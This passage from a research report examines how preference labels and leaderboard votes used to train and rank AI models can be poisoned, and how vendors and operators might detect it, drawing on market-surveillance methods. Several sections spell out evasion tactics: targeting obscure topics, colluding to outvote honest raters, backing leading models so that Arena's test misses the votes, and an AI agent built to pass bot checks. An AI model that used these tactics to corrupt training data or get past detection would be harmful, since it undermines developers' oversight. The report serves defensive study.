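Now take a rater who judges 80 percent of ordinary comparisons correctly, but always gives the wrong answer on one target topic that makes up 2 percent of the items. Overall accuracy falls only to 0.98 × 80, or 78.4 percent. If the vendor asks 500 gold questions, chance alone gives an 80 percent rater's score a standard error of

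√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. The lying costs 1.6 points, so it looks like slightly bad luck. More questions would not solve the problem. With 2,500 of them the gap would reach two standard errors, but many honest raters are presumably 78.4 percent accurate.

Averaging accuracy across all topics hides the evidence of manipulation. About ten of the 500 gold questions should concern the target topic, and the manipulator gets all ten wrong. An honest rater with 80 percent accuracy would do that about once in ten million times. A vendor who scored each topic separately would notice, as long as the gold questions covered the topic, but they probably would not cover an obscure one. If a subject made up 0.02 percent of the items, a random set of 500 gold questions would most likely contain none about it. A fixed number of poisoned labels also seems to do the most harm on obscure subjects.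 Vendors could plant comparisons on likely targets to fill part of this gap, but these would still need an accepted answer, which questions of taste or politics often lack.

### Attention checks, speed checks and AI agents

An attention check gives raters an instruction that anyone reading the text could follow, such as picking a particular option. A speed check flags raters who answer faster than they could have read the text. A manipulator who reads carefully passes both, and AI agents can now pass attention checks too.

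In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people whom research staff met in person. Five of the tests separated the agents from the people, but the attention check did not. The most effective test used typing patterns, because agents typed unusually fast or evenly, or produced text with very few keystrokes. Two others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

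The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five tests as a possible agent. This flagged 2.4 percent of the people they had met, 6 percent of respondents on Prolific and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed to new customers. Some of the flagged respondents may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

Agents that outside experts built without seeing the survey failed every time. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, passed the four it tried to evade. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not earn money from surveys. But a manipulator with a bet or a product launch at stake may not care, because 200 runs would cost only about $1,250.

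Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that in Prolific's own test, the company's authenticity checker recognized all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The lead author works for Prolific, and no errors in 124 cases is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4 percent.

A worker who asks a chatbot for help with a few answers is harder to catch than an AI agent that does the whole job. Sehgal and colleagues found such help in 1 percent of submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of it. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers, the category that includes preference labels, but Prolific's detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions. The 1 percent could be too high, because everyone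 in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because the researchers could not see their use of other chatbots. Because a few workers account for most of the assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across studies.

AI assistance can also look like coordination. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels may be skewed in the same direction without any contact between them. In the seven-platform survey, respondents who failed the tests rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did (2.47 versus 1.04 on average).

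### Agreement between raters

When several people judge the same item, a vendor can compare their labels without knowing the right answer. The plain share of matching labels is misleading, because two people who click at random between two options already match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected from chance. Two raters who match on 75 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent, have a kappa of 0.5. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two raters. Zhao and colleagues used it to measure agreement among their four students, who often disagreed despite taking care. They note that manipulators can pass off their votes as ordinary disagreement by asking open-ended questions, where either vote looks reasonable.

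Two raters who collude to give the same false answers on a small topic barely raise their overall agreement rate. Two independent raters who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of two-way comparisons, because both are right on 64 percent and both are wrong on 4 percent. If they collude on a topic that makes up 2 percent of the items, their agreement rises to 68.6 percent. They would need about 21,000 items in common for this difference to reach two standard errors.

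### The Dawid-Skene method

A vendor with several labels per item also has to combine them into one answer. A majority vote treats all raters alike. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that gives accurate raters more weight and estimates their accuracy from the labels alone. *Minority Reports* (2025) includes both approaches in its review of ways to combine workers' labels. The Dawid-Skene method usually runs as follows:

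1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guess to estimate that rater's error rates. The full method keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, such as choosing B when A is better.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Put these probabilities in place of the guess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

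In a simpler version, the one-coin model, each rater has a single accuracy p. If A and B are equally likely at the start, a vote for A multiplies the odds in favor of A by

p / (1 − p)

and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. A rater with 90 percent accuracy has a factor of 9, while one with 60 percent accuracy has a factor of only 1.5. The good rater therefore outweighs five of the poor ones, whose factors multiply to 7.6.

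Multiplying the factors is correct only if raters err independently given the true answer. If one rater copies another, the two labels are a single piece of evidence, but the formula counts them as two. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* points out that the usual model also assumes a rater's error rate is the same on every task. Manipulators who lie together about one topic violate both assumptions.

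Suppose five raters each label 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern the target. On the other 900, all five are right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. On the target comparisons, the two honest raters are still right 90 percent of the time, but the three colluders always give the same false answer. The colluders' true overall accuracy is 81 percent, and the honest raters' is 90 percent.

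The majority vote is wrong on all 100 target comparisons, because the colluders have three votes out of five. Measured against this first guess, the colluders appear to be about 91 percent accurate and the honest raters about 82 percent. In the next step, each colluder's vote has a factor of about 10, and each honest vote a factor of about 4.6. Even when both honest raters give the right answer, the odds in favor of the false one are

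(0.91 / 0.09)³ / (0.82 / 0.18)² ≈ 50

to 1. If the method had trusted all five raters equally, at 90 percent accuracy, the odds would have been 9 to 1. Further rounds barely change the estimates. The method ends up about 98 percent sure of a lie and blames the people who contradicted it.

With only two colluders among the five, the honest raters would win the majority vote on about 73 percent of the target comparisons. The first round would then estimate accuracy at about 84 percent for the colluders and about 89 percent for the honest raters, so the method would start to correct the problem.

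Raters' errors can also be correlated without collusion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that shared stressful conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have not measured the effect.

### Research on adversarial raters

Many methods work reasonably well while honest raters have a clear majority. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers and five experts, then added up to 40 saboteurs. The two best methods, both probabilistic, stayed accurate until about 35 percent of the workers were saboteurs, although their results became more erratic. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once the share reached about 30 percent. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a method that can estimate workers' error rates even when almost half of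 them collude perfectly. This method would not help in the example with three colluders among five raters.

Jagabathula and colleagues tried to find the adversaries directly. When workers disagree on a task, their simpler algorithm splits one penalty point equally among the workers on each side. A lone dissenter gets a whole point, while each of four workers on the other side gets a quarter. The algorithm averages each worker's penalties over all of their tasks and treats workers with high averages as suspects. Across five real datasets, removing up to ten suspects improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8 percent on average.

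This algorithm also depends on an honest majority. If three colluders disagree with two honest raters, each colluder gets a third of a point and each honest rater gets half a point. More generally, the paper proves that if honest raters never make mistakes, k sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest raters. Suppose two groups of equal size give opposite answers to the same tasks. The labels would be the same whichever group was honest, so no calculation on the labels alone can show which group is lying.

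A much smaller group can do damage if it chooses its ratings well. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that, like Dawid-Skene, alternate between estimating the answers and estimating each rater's reliability, but that work on numerical ratings. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers added enough attackers to make up about a tenth of the workforce. The attackers knew everyone else's ratings and kept their own within the range honest workers had used, to avoid looking like outliers.

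The average squared error rose to 93.69 on the targeted texts, which means a typical shift of about 9.7 points. Under the paper's rules, a text with ten honest ratings received only one attacker. In a plain average of 11 ratings, that attacker would have had to be about 107 points away from the others to cause this shift, so the method probably gave the attacker more than an average share of the weight. One likely reason is that the method adds up a rater's distances from the consensus over all items, so an account that rates few items builds up little distance and keeps a high weight.

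Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses, and both reduced the errors substantially. One divides an item's raters into groups, averages each group's ratings and takes the median of these averages. The other estimates how strongly each rater influences the result and removes suspicious raters before combining the ratings.

Evidence about real colluders is rare because they seldom confess. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses product ratings from 123 people, about 30 percent of whom had admitted to colluding. The colluders worked in roughly six groups of two to 11 members, and some copied another member's ratings with small changes to avoid the work. The detection algorithm subtracts each product's average rating, compares every pair of raters across 20 products, and flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.

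The detection method found 95 percent of the colluders, and 86 percent of the people it flagged had admitted to colluding. These figures imply that it also flagged about 7 percent of the other raters, some of whom may have been colluders who did not confess. If the same error rates applied to a workforce in which 1 percent colluded, only about 12 percent of the flagged people would be colluders. The copied ratings had shifted the average for one product by 17.9 percent, but when the researchers counted each detected group as a single rater, the largest remaining shift was 2.9 percent.

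These colluders wanted to be paid and copied almost all their ratings, which made them easy to match to one another. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues say a typical manipulator would instead rate most products near the average and give extreme ratings to a few targets. They also warn that the algorithm may perform worse on tasks with a right answer, because accurate raters naturally agree.

### Repeated items

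All these comparisons require several people to judge the same item. Customers and comparison-site visitors write their own prompts, so usually nobody else sees the same pair of answers. Arena's test for anomalous voters instead compares each voter's ratings with past ratings. Paid raters can judge the same items, but that costs more, and on matters of taste, comparing their judgments may reveal little about the quality of their work.

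*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to monitor paid raters when there is no true answer. In its model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Careful judgments still vary from person to person. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A, a careful rater picks A with 60 percent probability.

An expert who checks the labels has the same problem. If the expert also has a 60 percent chance of preferring A, a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 52 percent of the time, and a random clicker 50 percent. The gap would reach two standard errors only after about 2,500 checks. Many real comparisons are clearer than this, but on three of four public datasets, the paper finds that an ideal inspector would still need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to keep errors at a reasonable level. Inspecting a few hundred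 of every 1,000 labels would take so much expert time that a company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

The paper's alternative is to show raters some of the same comparisons twice. The probability that a rater gives the same answer both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that even a careful rater guesses on the repeat. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater matches their own earlier answer 95 percent of the time, and a random clicker 50 percent. This gap stays the same however much people's tastes differ, and the company doesn't have to hire an expert.

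Liu and colleagues do not assume that raters have bad intentions. Repeated items are a poor test for manipulators, because someone who always votes for the same company's model will usually give the same answer twice. A script that follows a fixed rule would be perfectly consistent, so it could score higher than an honest person who sometimes reconsiders.

### Removing raters

A vendor may retrain or dismiss raters who score low on these checks, or discard their labels. If careless raters made only random errors, removing them would make the data less noisy without changing the average judgment much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where removal changed the judgments considerably.

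Researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. A developer who trained on the filtered labels would therefore teach the model a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without intending to.

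The stricter raters were not necessarily better judges. Part of the pattern may arise simply because a person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained little of it. They leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

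A vendor that automatically removes low-scoring raters can also help a manipulator. In the five-rater example, the Dawid-Skene method gave the two honest raters the lowest scores. If the vendor dismissed them, nobody would be left to contradict the colluders on the next batch.

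## How securities markets are watched for manipulation

People buy and sell stocks for many honest reasons, so an order can't be marked right or wrong on its own, the way an answer to a gold question can. Surveillance teams therefore look at who placed the order, what the same person did just before and after, and how the price moved. Preference labels on matters of taste are hard to judge for the same reason, so the methods of exchanges and regulators are worth examining.

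### Orders, trades and owners

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, such as "buy 100 shares at $10 or less". An investor gives it to a broker, a firm that trades on customers' behalf, and the broker sends it to an exchange. If nobody is selling at that price, the order waits in the order book, a list that other traders can usually see without names. The investor can cancel the order until a trade happens, which is when the exchange matches a buy order with a sell order. The buyer and seller are each other's counterparties. The price people quote for a stock is normally the price of its latest trade.

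The beneficial owner of an account is the person who gains or loses from what it holds. The account may be in someone else's name, since people can trade through a company or a nominee account opened by a relative. US rules on large traders depend more on who controls an account. The *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, explains that these rules cover anyone who decides what one or more accounts trade, directly or through other people, once the accounts together trade two million shares or $20 million in a day. These traders must register with the SEC and give their identification number to every broker they use.

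### Four kinds of manipulation

In wash trading, the same beneficial owner is on both sides of a trade. One of the owner's accounts sells to another, which looks to outsiders like lively demand. This leaves a series of trades between linked accounts that do not change the owner's total holding.

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $10.05, but buyers are bidding only $10.00. The trader enters orders to buy 50,000 shares at $9.98. Other people take this as a sign of demand and raise their bids. The trader then sells the 1,000 shares at $10.05 and cancels the orders to buy. Layering is spoofing with false orders spread over several prices. Both leave a record of large cancelled orders on one side of the order book around the time of a small trade on the other.

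Marking the close means buying or selling heavily in the last minutes of the day to move the closing price. Funds use that price to calculate their performance, and it determines the payouts on many financial contracts. *Measuring closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2007) studied actual cases and found that returns and trading activity rose at the end of the day and prices fell back the next morning.

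In a pump-and-dump scheme, manipulators buy cheap shares in a small company, talk the price up with misleading promotion, and sell to the people they have persuaded. The trading pattern is quiet buying, then a surge in price and volume, then heavy selling by the early buyers and a price collapse. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has seen a rise in such schemes involving small companies, some run through nominee accounts.

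### The order record

The Consolidated Audit Trail is US regulators' central record of orders in stocks and listed options. Before it existed, regulators had to piece together records from many systems. One of these, the electronic blue sheets system, is still in use but covers only completed trades, so a spoofer's cancelled orders do not appear in it. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Audit Trail in 2012, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024.

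Every broker and exchange reports when it receives, passes on, changes, cancels or fills an order. The central database links the reports on each order in a chain and gives the chain one identifier. An investigator can then follow an order from start to finish, even if it goes from one broker to another and then to an exchange.

The chain of events only makes sense if the clocks that recorded it agree. Whether an order looks like spoofing may depend on whether the trader cancelled it just before or just after other people moved their prices. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed that firms keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, check them before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for three years. Two clocks that meet this limit can still differ by up to a tenth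 of a second. Preference labels need less precise timing because people take seconds or minutes to read two answers. A comparison site can timestamp every vote with its own server's clock. A developer who merges records from several vendors would need to check that their clocks and time zones match, but not to the millisecond.

The Audit Trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion two years earlier. That is about 600 billion per trading day, so it takes in as many events as Arena's 82 million votes within seconds. The SEC expected the system to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was $248 million, and after some savings they budgeted $156 million for 2026. Feedback operators handle far less data, so they could easily afford to store every comparison they show, including those nobody judges.

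### Customer identities

The Audit Trail was meant to hold customers' personal details as well, but the SEC has removed them in steps. In 2020 it dropped tax numbers, full birth dates and account numbers for individuals. In February 2025 it told firms they no longer had to report the names, addresses and birth years of people in the United States, because criminals could use these details to impersonate customers after a breach (Markets Media, *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT*, 2025). An order of January 2026 made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the exchanges delete the details they had already collected.

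Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers and exchanges, because the system gives each customer a code. To learn who a customer is, they have to ask a broker. A feedback vendor could similarly give the developer a stable code for each rater, keep the names itself, and reveal a name only when an investigation called for it.

The code's reliability depends on the identity information behind it. After the 2025 exemption, brokers still had to report a transformed version of each person's tax number, according to Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting*. The transformed number lets the system recognize the same customer at two brokers without storing the tax number itself. But a nominee has a different tax number from the person behind the trades, and would presumably get a different code. A comparison site that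 asks only for an email address has even less information for linking accounts to one person.

The system is still changing. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new way of generating the codes (FTF News, *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*) and allowed the deletion of data more than three years old (Markets Media, *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years*, 2026). In April it began reviewing, among other things, whether to scrap the Audit Trail. Its November proposal would instead put the SEC in charge of the system, which 29 exchanges and associations now run, and fund it with money from Congress. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

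### Alerts and baselines

Software searches the records for suspicious patterns. FINRA runs hundreds of surveillance algorithms, according to FINRA's *Technology*. Exchanges and regulators choose different rules and thresholds, but Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2012), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, say that all alert systems use measures of price and volume. For marking the close, three useful measures are how far the price moved at the end of the day, how much buying exceeded selling, and how much of the price move had reversed by the next morning. The last measure can't be used in real time.

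None of the three means much without a baseline. A 2 percent rise in the last half hour is remarkable for a stock that usually moves by 0.3 percent, but not for one that often moves by 3 percent. Normal behavior also varies among traders. Market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, revise their prices all day and cancel most of their orders, so an alert for anyone who cancels 90 percent of their orders would flag them constantly. It would also miss a small investor who normally cancels nothing and suddenly cancels half. A sensible alert therefore compares an account with its own past and with similar accounts.

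Brokers must also monitor their customers' trading, and many do it badly. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the failings that FINRA found. Some firms had systems that could not detect common schemes such as spoofing or wash trades. Others had set poor thresholds, or had not adapted them to the type of security or account. McGuireWoods adds that firms did too little to review trading across customers, which is how they would detect a scheme that uses several accounts.

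Another kind of alert flags dominance by a single trader. Trillium, a company that sells surveillance software, searches for periods when one trader accounts for a large share of all the orders on one side of the book for one stock. Trillium told Markets Media that manipulation is most likely at these times because one person has outsized influence on the price. FINRA had objected to Trillium's own trading as an attempt to set off price movements. A similar rule for feedback would flag periods when one account or group supplies an unusual share of the votes on a model or the labels on a subject.

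A manipulator can weaken such alerts by spreading orders over several brokers, none of which sees the full pattern. In Behavox's *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*, a FINRA official says that about 90 percent of the alerts from FINRA's cross-market surveillance involve more than one exchange, and about 70 percent involve more than one broker. These shares may well be lower for manipulation in general, because a system built to look across markets will tend to find cases that cross them. Similarly, if a developer buys labels from three vendors and each vendor checks only its own raters, none of them will see the full pattern of a campaign spread across all three.

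### From an alert to a report

An alert is only a starting point. An analyst replays the orders around it, checks whether news explains the trading, and looks up the account's history and its links to other accounts. If an innocent explanation fits the evidence, the analyst normally closes the alert.

If it doesn't, the analyst widens the search, which can uncover much that the software missed. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš call this indirect detection. Their confirmed cases include days when the manipulator tried to push up the closing price but it stayed flat or fell, perhaps because the buying only slowed a decline. An alert for price jumps would not have flagged those days. Investigators found them by checking the records of traders they already suspected, or because somebody complained. A developer who catches one dishonest account could likewise check its old labels, if they are still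 on file.

Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since July 2016, requires exchanges and firms that arrange or carry out trades to monitor for abuse. They must report suspicious transactions and orders, including cancelled orders, to the regulator without delay in a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). The UK kept a version of the rule when it left the EU.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 3,806 of these reports in 2025. Only 679 concerned market manipulation, and two thirds of those involved shares. Another 3,124 concerned insider dealing, which is trading on confidential information. The total was down from 4,527 in 2024, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*. Insider dealing seems to account for the whole decline, since reports about it fell by 21 percent, according to Hickman and Rose's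 *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026). If the counts are comparable, reports of manipulation must have risen by between 14 and 24 percent.

The FCA also received 302 "market observations", a separate kind of report. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), nearly 200 of them were about manipulation, a much larger share than among the STORs.

Investigators rely heavily on reports from firms. According to ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*, more than 70 percent of UK market abuse investigations start from a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). ACA sells compliance services, and its figure doesn't show how many reports lead to no action. AI developers have no comparable stream of reports from rating vendors unless they ask for one in the contract.

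### How much manipulation surveillance catches

Regulators don't know how many manipulators they miss. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tried to estimate how much manipulation of closing prices was caught and how much was missed on four exchanges in the United States and Canada. They collected every prosecuted case with usable data, which gave them 184 instances, each involving one stock on one day between 1998 and 2005. They compared these with about 1.25 million closing prices for which nobody had been prosecuted.

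Prosecuted manipulation made up 0.004 percent of all closing prices. If M is the chance that someone manipulates a closing price, and D is the chance that a manipulated one leads to prosecution, then

M × D = 0.00004

This fits a market where manipulation is rare and regulators catch much of it, such as M = 0.01 percent and D = 40 percent. It fits just as well a market where manipulation is more common and regulators catch little of it, such as M = 1.1 percent and D = 0.36 percent. To tell these apart, the researchers needed facts that affect one factor but not the other. For example, a price that falls back the next morning can draw a regulator's attention, but it can't have influenced the decision to manipulate the day before.

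They explain the idea with an invented population of 100 people. Half are clever and half are not, and each half contains ten manipulators, all unusually willing to take risks. Regulators catch nine of the ten in the less clever half and only one in the clever half. Counting only those caught gives ten manipulators instead of the true 20. But in the less clever half, where detection works well, nine of the ten risk-takers were caught. Applying that rate to the ten risk-takers in the clever half gives nine there too, for a total of 18. The real model makes such inferences in both directions at once, with many more variables.

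The paper estimates that manipulators affected about 1.1 percent of closing prices, or nearly three closes a year for the average stock, although the cases cluster in certain stocks and on certain days. It also estimates that regulators prosecuted about 0.4 percent of these cases. For each one prosecuted, 308 to 326 were not.

These figures need some caution, and their order of magnitude is more believable than the exact ratio. The 184 instances come from only eight legal cases, so the evidence of what manipulation looks like reflects a few manipulators. The method also extrapolates far beyond the observed data. The most recent case dates from 2005, well before the Audit Trail.

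More importantly, the 0.4 percent is not the sensitivity of the alerts, because the model treats detection and prosecution as one step. Regulators told the researchers that they do not prosecute a significant proportion of the manipulation they find. An honest investor in a hurry can make the same trades as a manipulator, so a prosecutor has to prove intent, often with a recorded phone call or an email. Some regulators warn the trader instead. A developer needs much less evidence to exclude an account's labels from a training run, so it could act on many cases that a prosecutor would drop.

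The rest of the gap arises because manipulators avoid attention. For the 1 percent of closing prices that the researchers ranked most likely to be manipulated, the average chance that an alert would expose manipulation was 0.06 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the others. These are the model's estimates, but they fit the cases in which the price hardly moved. Manipulators also preferred stocks that few analysts follow, and avoided both the most heavily traded stocks, whose prices are hard to move, and those that hardly trade at all, which offer little to gain. Preference data may follow the same pattern, since a manipulator who picks an obscure subject still needs a reason to care about it.

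Surveillance appears to work better with more funding. In the same study, a 1 percent larger regulatory budget was associated with 2 percent less manipulation and a 1.5 percent higher rate of prosecution. These estimates rely mainly on changes in budgets over time, so other changes in the same years could explain part of the association.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives 730 new disciplinary actions for 2024, for breaches of every kind, but no regulator seems to publish how many alerts its software raises or how many are false. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested their model by predicting each legal case from the others, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90. As a rough illustration, a detector with that score might catch 30 percent of manipulated closing prices while flagging 1 percent of innocent ones. On a day with 5,000 stocks, 55 of them manipulated, it would raise about 16 correct alerts and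 49 false ones. Three quarters of its alerts would be false, even though researchers would rate the detector as excellent. The share may be higher in practice, because the test used only cases that regulators had managed to prosecute.

### Market terms and their counterparts in feedback

Each part of the order record has a rough equivalent in a record of human feedback:

| Market | Feedback | Where the match fails |
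|---|---|---|
| Order | Comparison shown to an account | Traders choose what to order. The operator usually chooses which models or answers to compare. |
| Trade | Vote or other preference label | A trade needs a counterparty. A vote does not. |
| Cancellation | Abstention after seeing a comparison | Other traders react to an order before its cancellation. Voters do not see each other's abstentions. |
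| Price | Leaderboard rating or reward score | Later prices and company profits help to expose a false stock price. Preferences have no outside price. |
| Beneficial owner | Controller | An owner's profit shows up in trading records. A controller's gain, if there is one, lies elsewhere. |

The lack of a counterparty matters because a counterparty can report manipulation. Someone who bought shares at an inflated price has lost money and may complain, and complaints are one way regulators learn of schemes that set off no alert. The harm from a false vote is spread across the developers whose models drop in the ranking, and they can't see which votes caused the drop.

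Voting also requires only time, not money. A trader who marks the close by buying 10,000 shares at $10.20 loses $2,000 if the price is back at $10.00 the next morning, and must expect to gain more than that elsewhere. Even a spoofer risks somebody filling the false orders before they can be cancelled. These costs limit how long a manipulator can continue and rule out anyone without money. Voters face no such limit, so surveillance of votes has to allow for people with much weaker motives, such as a grudge.

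Investigators of a market scheme can often learn from trading records who made money from it. Vote records lack this information because the comparison site or vendor does not see the manipulator's reward. If the reward was a winning bet, betting records would help, provided that the betting site agreed to share them.

Leaderboards have no outside price, so their operators lack one of the best signs of manipulation, a quick reversal. After a manipulator marks the close, other traders can profit by trading against the false price, and the reversal the next morning both corrects the price and exposes the scheme. Nobody profits from correcting a leaderboard. False votes stay in the count and honest votes dilute them only slowly, so the operator may never see the rating reverse.

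Marking the close nevertheless applies best to model rankings. A betting contract on the ranking gives bettors a reason to manipulate it just before the contract's deadline, much as a year-end valuation gives a fund a reason to push up closing prices. An operator can watch the hours before that deadline as an exchange watches the last minutes of trading. Wash trading applies less well. Someone who controls many accounts can fake broad support, but the accounts only vote the same way, so there are no matching purchases and sales to reveal them.

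Spoofing has no real equivalent in voting, because abstaining does not mislead anybody, but abstentions are still worth recording. An account that requests many comparisons and votes only when one model appears, like the attacker that Huang and colleagues simulated, would stand out much like a trader who cancels nearly every order. The operator also picks the models at random, so it knows how often an honest account should see each one. Exchanges lack this baseline because traders choose what to buy.

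## Testing the flow of votes for anomalies

Stock exchanges generate alerts by comparing a trader's orders with a baseline, and a comparison site can do the same with votes. It can check whether one account votes the way other people have voted on the same models, or whether the votes on one model have shifted overall. Researchers have published tests of single voters and tried them on Arena's data. Factories have long used charts to spot shifts in a stream of measurements, and simple calculations show what such charts could detect in votes.

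### Arena's test for single voters

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a test that treats each IP address as one user. Whenever the user votes, the test looks up all past votes on the same pair of models. The two models in a pair have a fixed order, and the verdict is 1 if the second model wins and 0 if the first one does. The test then calculates a p-value, which is small when past voters rarely gave such a verdict:

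p = (1 + past votes on the pair with the same or a higher verdict) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

If the second model won 20 of 99 past votes, a new vote for it has a p-value of 21/100, or 0.21. One such vote means nothing, since a fifth of honest people vote that way. Fisher's combination test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds up the evidence from a user's first j votes:

M = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

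If the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, M would follow a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom and grow by 2 per vote on average. The test flags a user whose M is too high to be likely by chance. It runs at five random moments in the first 100 votes, so that users can't time their good behavior to the checks, and each check uses a fifth of the total false alarm rate α. With α at 0.1, the threshold after 50 votes is about 131. A user who had voted 50 times for models that normally win a quarter of the time would have an M of 139 and be flagged.

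To evaluate the test, the researchers hand-picked 25 anomalous users who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. They compared these with a random sample of 25 users who had at least 50 votes and normal-looking prompts. With α at 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the normal users, a sensitivity of 52 percent and a false positive rate of 4 percent. The paper's "90% true positive" rate is actually the test's precision, the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). Half of the users in this sample were anomalous, and precision would be much lower on a site where few are. Because the sample was small, one false alarm among 25 normal users is consistent with a true false positive rate anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percent.

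The anomalous users were spammers, and nothing suggests that they wanted a particular model to win. Even so, the test missed nearly half of them. Chiang and colleagues found that the users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time, as would a manipulator who lies only about one model.

The formula as published also cannot expose someone who promotes a leading model. A vote for the first model in a pair always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M. A vote for a second model that normally wins 60 percent of the time adds 1.02, about half of what the threshold allows per vote. An account could cast thousands of such votes without triggering an alert. In general, M exceeds the threshold only if the account keeps voting for models that win less than about 37 percent of the time. The test can therefore expose someone who promotes a weak model, but the bets described earlier are on the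 leading ones.

In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The entry does not give the formula, which may differ from the published one. It says the filter targets users who vote arbitrarily, regardless of the quality of the answers, so the filter seems to be aimed more at low effort than at manipulation. Arena also limits how many votes count from the most frequently repeated prompts, which by itself should remove many votes from people who repeatedly enter "hi".

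At least one other site uses the published test. SciArena, where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature, counts a public vote only if the voter passes the test (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025). Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 133 public votes and judged 12 to be wrong. This suggests that few votes were careless, but a manipulator's vote for a good answer would also have looked reasonable.

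### Likelihood tests and imitation

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a different test. It starts from the probability L that an ordinary voter would have cast exactly the votes that the account cast, and turns it into a score:

T = −2 ln L

The test then simulates many ordinary voters and calculates the same score for each. It flags the account if fewer than 1 percent of them score as high.

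In the researchers' simulations, this test detected an attacker who always voted for the target and chose at random in all other comparisons. Those other comparisons are the great majority, so the random votes probably contributed more to the detection than the votes for the target did. When the attacker instead followed the public ranking in the other comparisons, roughly as an ordinary voter does, the test stopped working. Like Arena's test, it also misses an account that always backs the favorite. T measures how surprising the votes are, and such an account's votes are less surprising than those of an honest voter, who sometimes prefers the underdog.

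Huang and colleagues then simulated an operator who publishes slightly wrong scores. An attacker who relies on these scores votes according to the false ranking, so the operator can test whether an account's votes fit the false scores better than the true ones. Adding more noise made detection easier but moved the public ranking further from the true one. Few leaderboard operators could accept a less accurate ranking, since people visit for the ranking. The method would also fail against an attacker who learned the models' strengths from another source.

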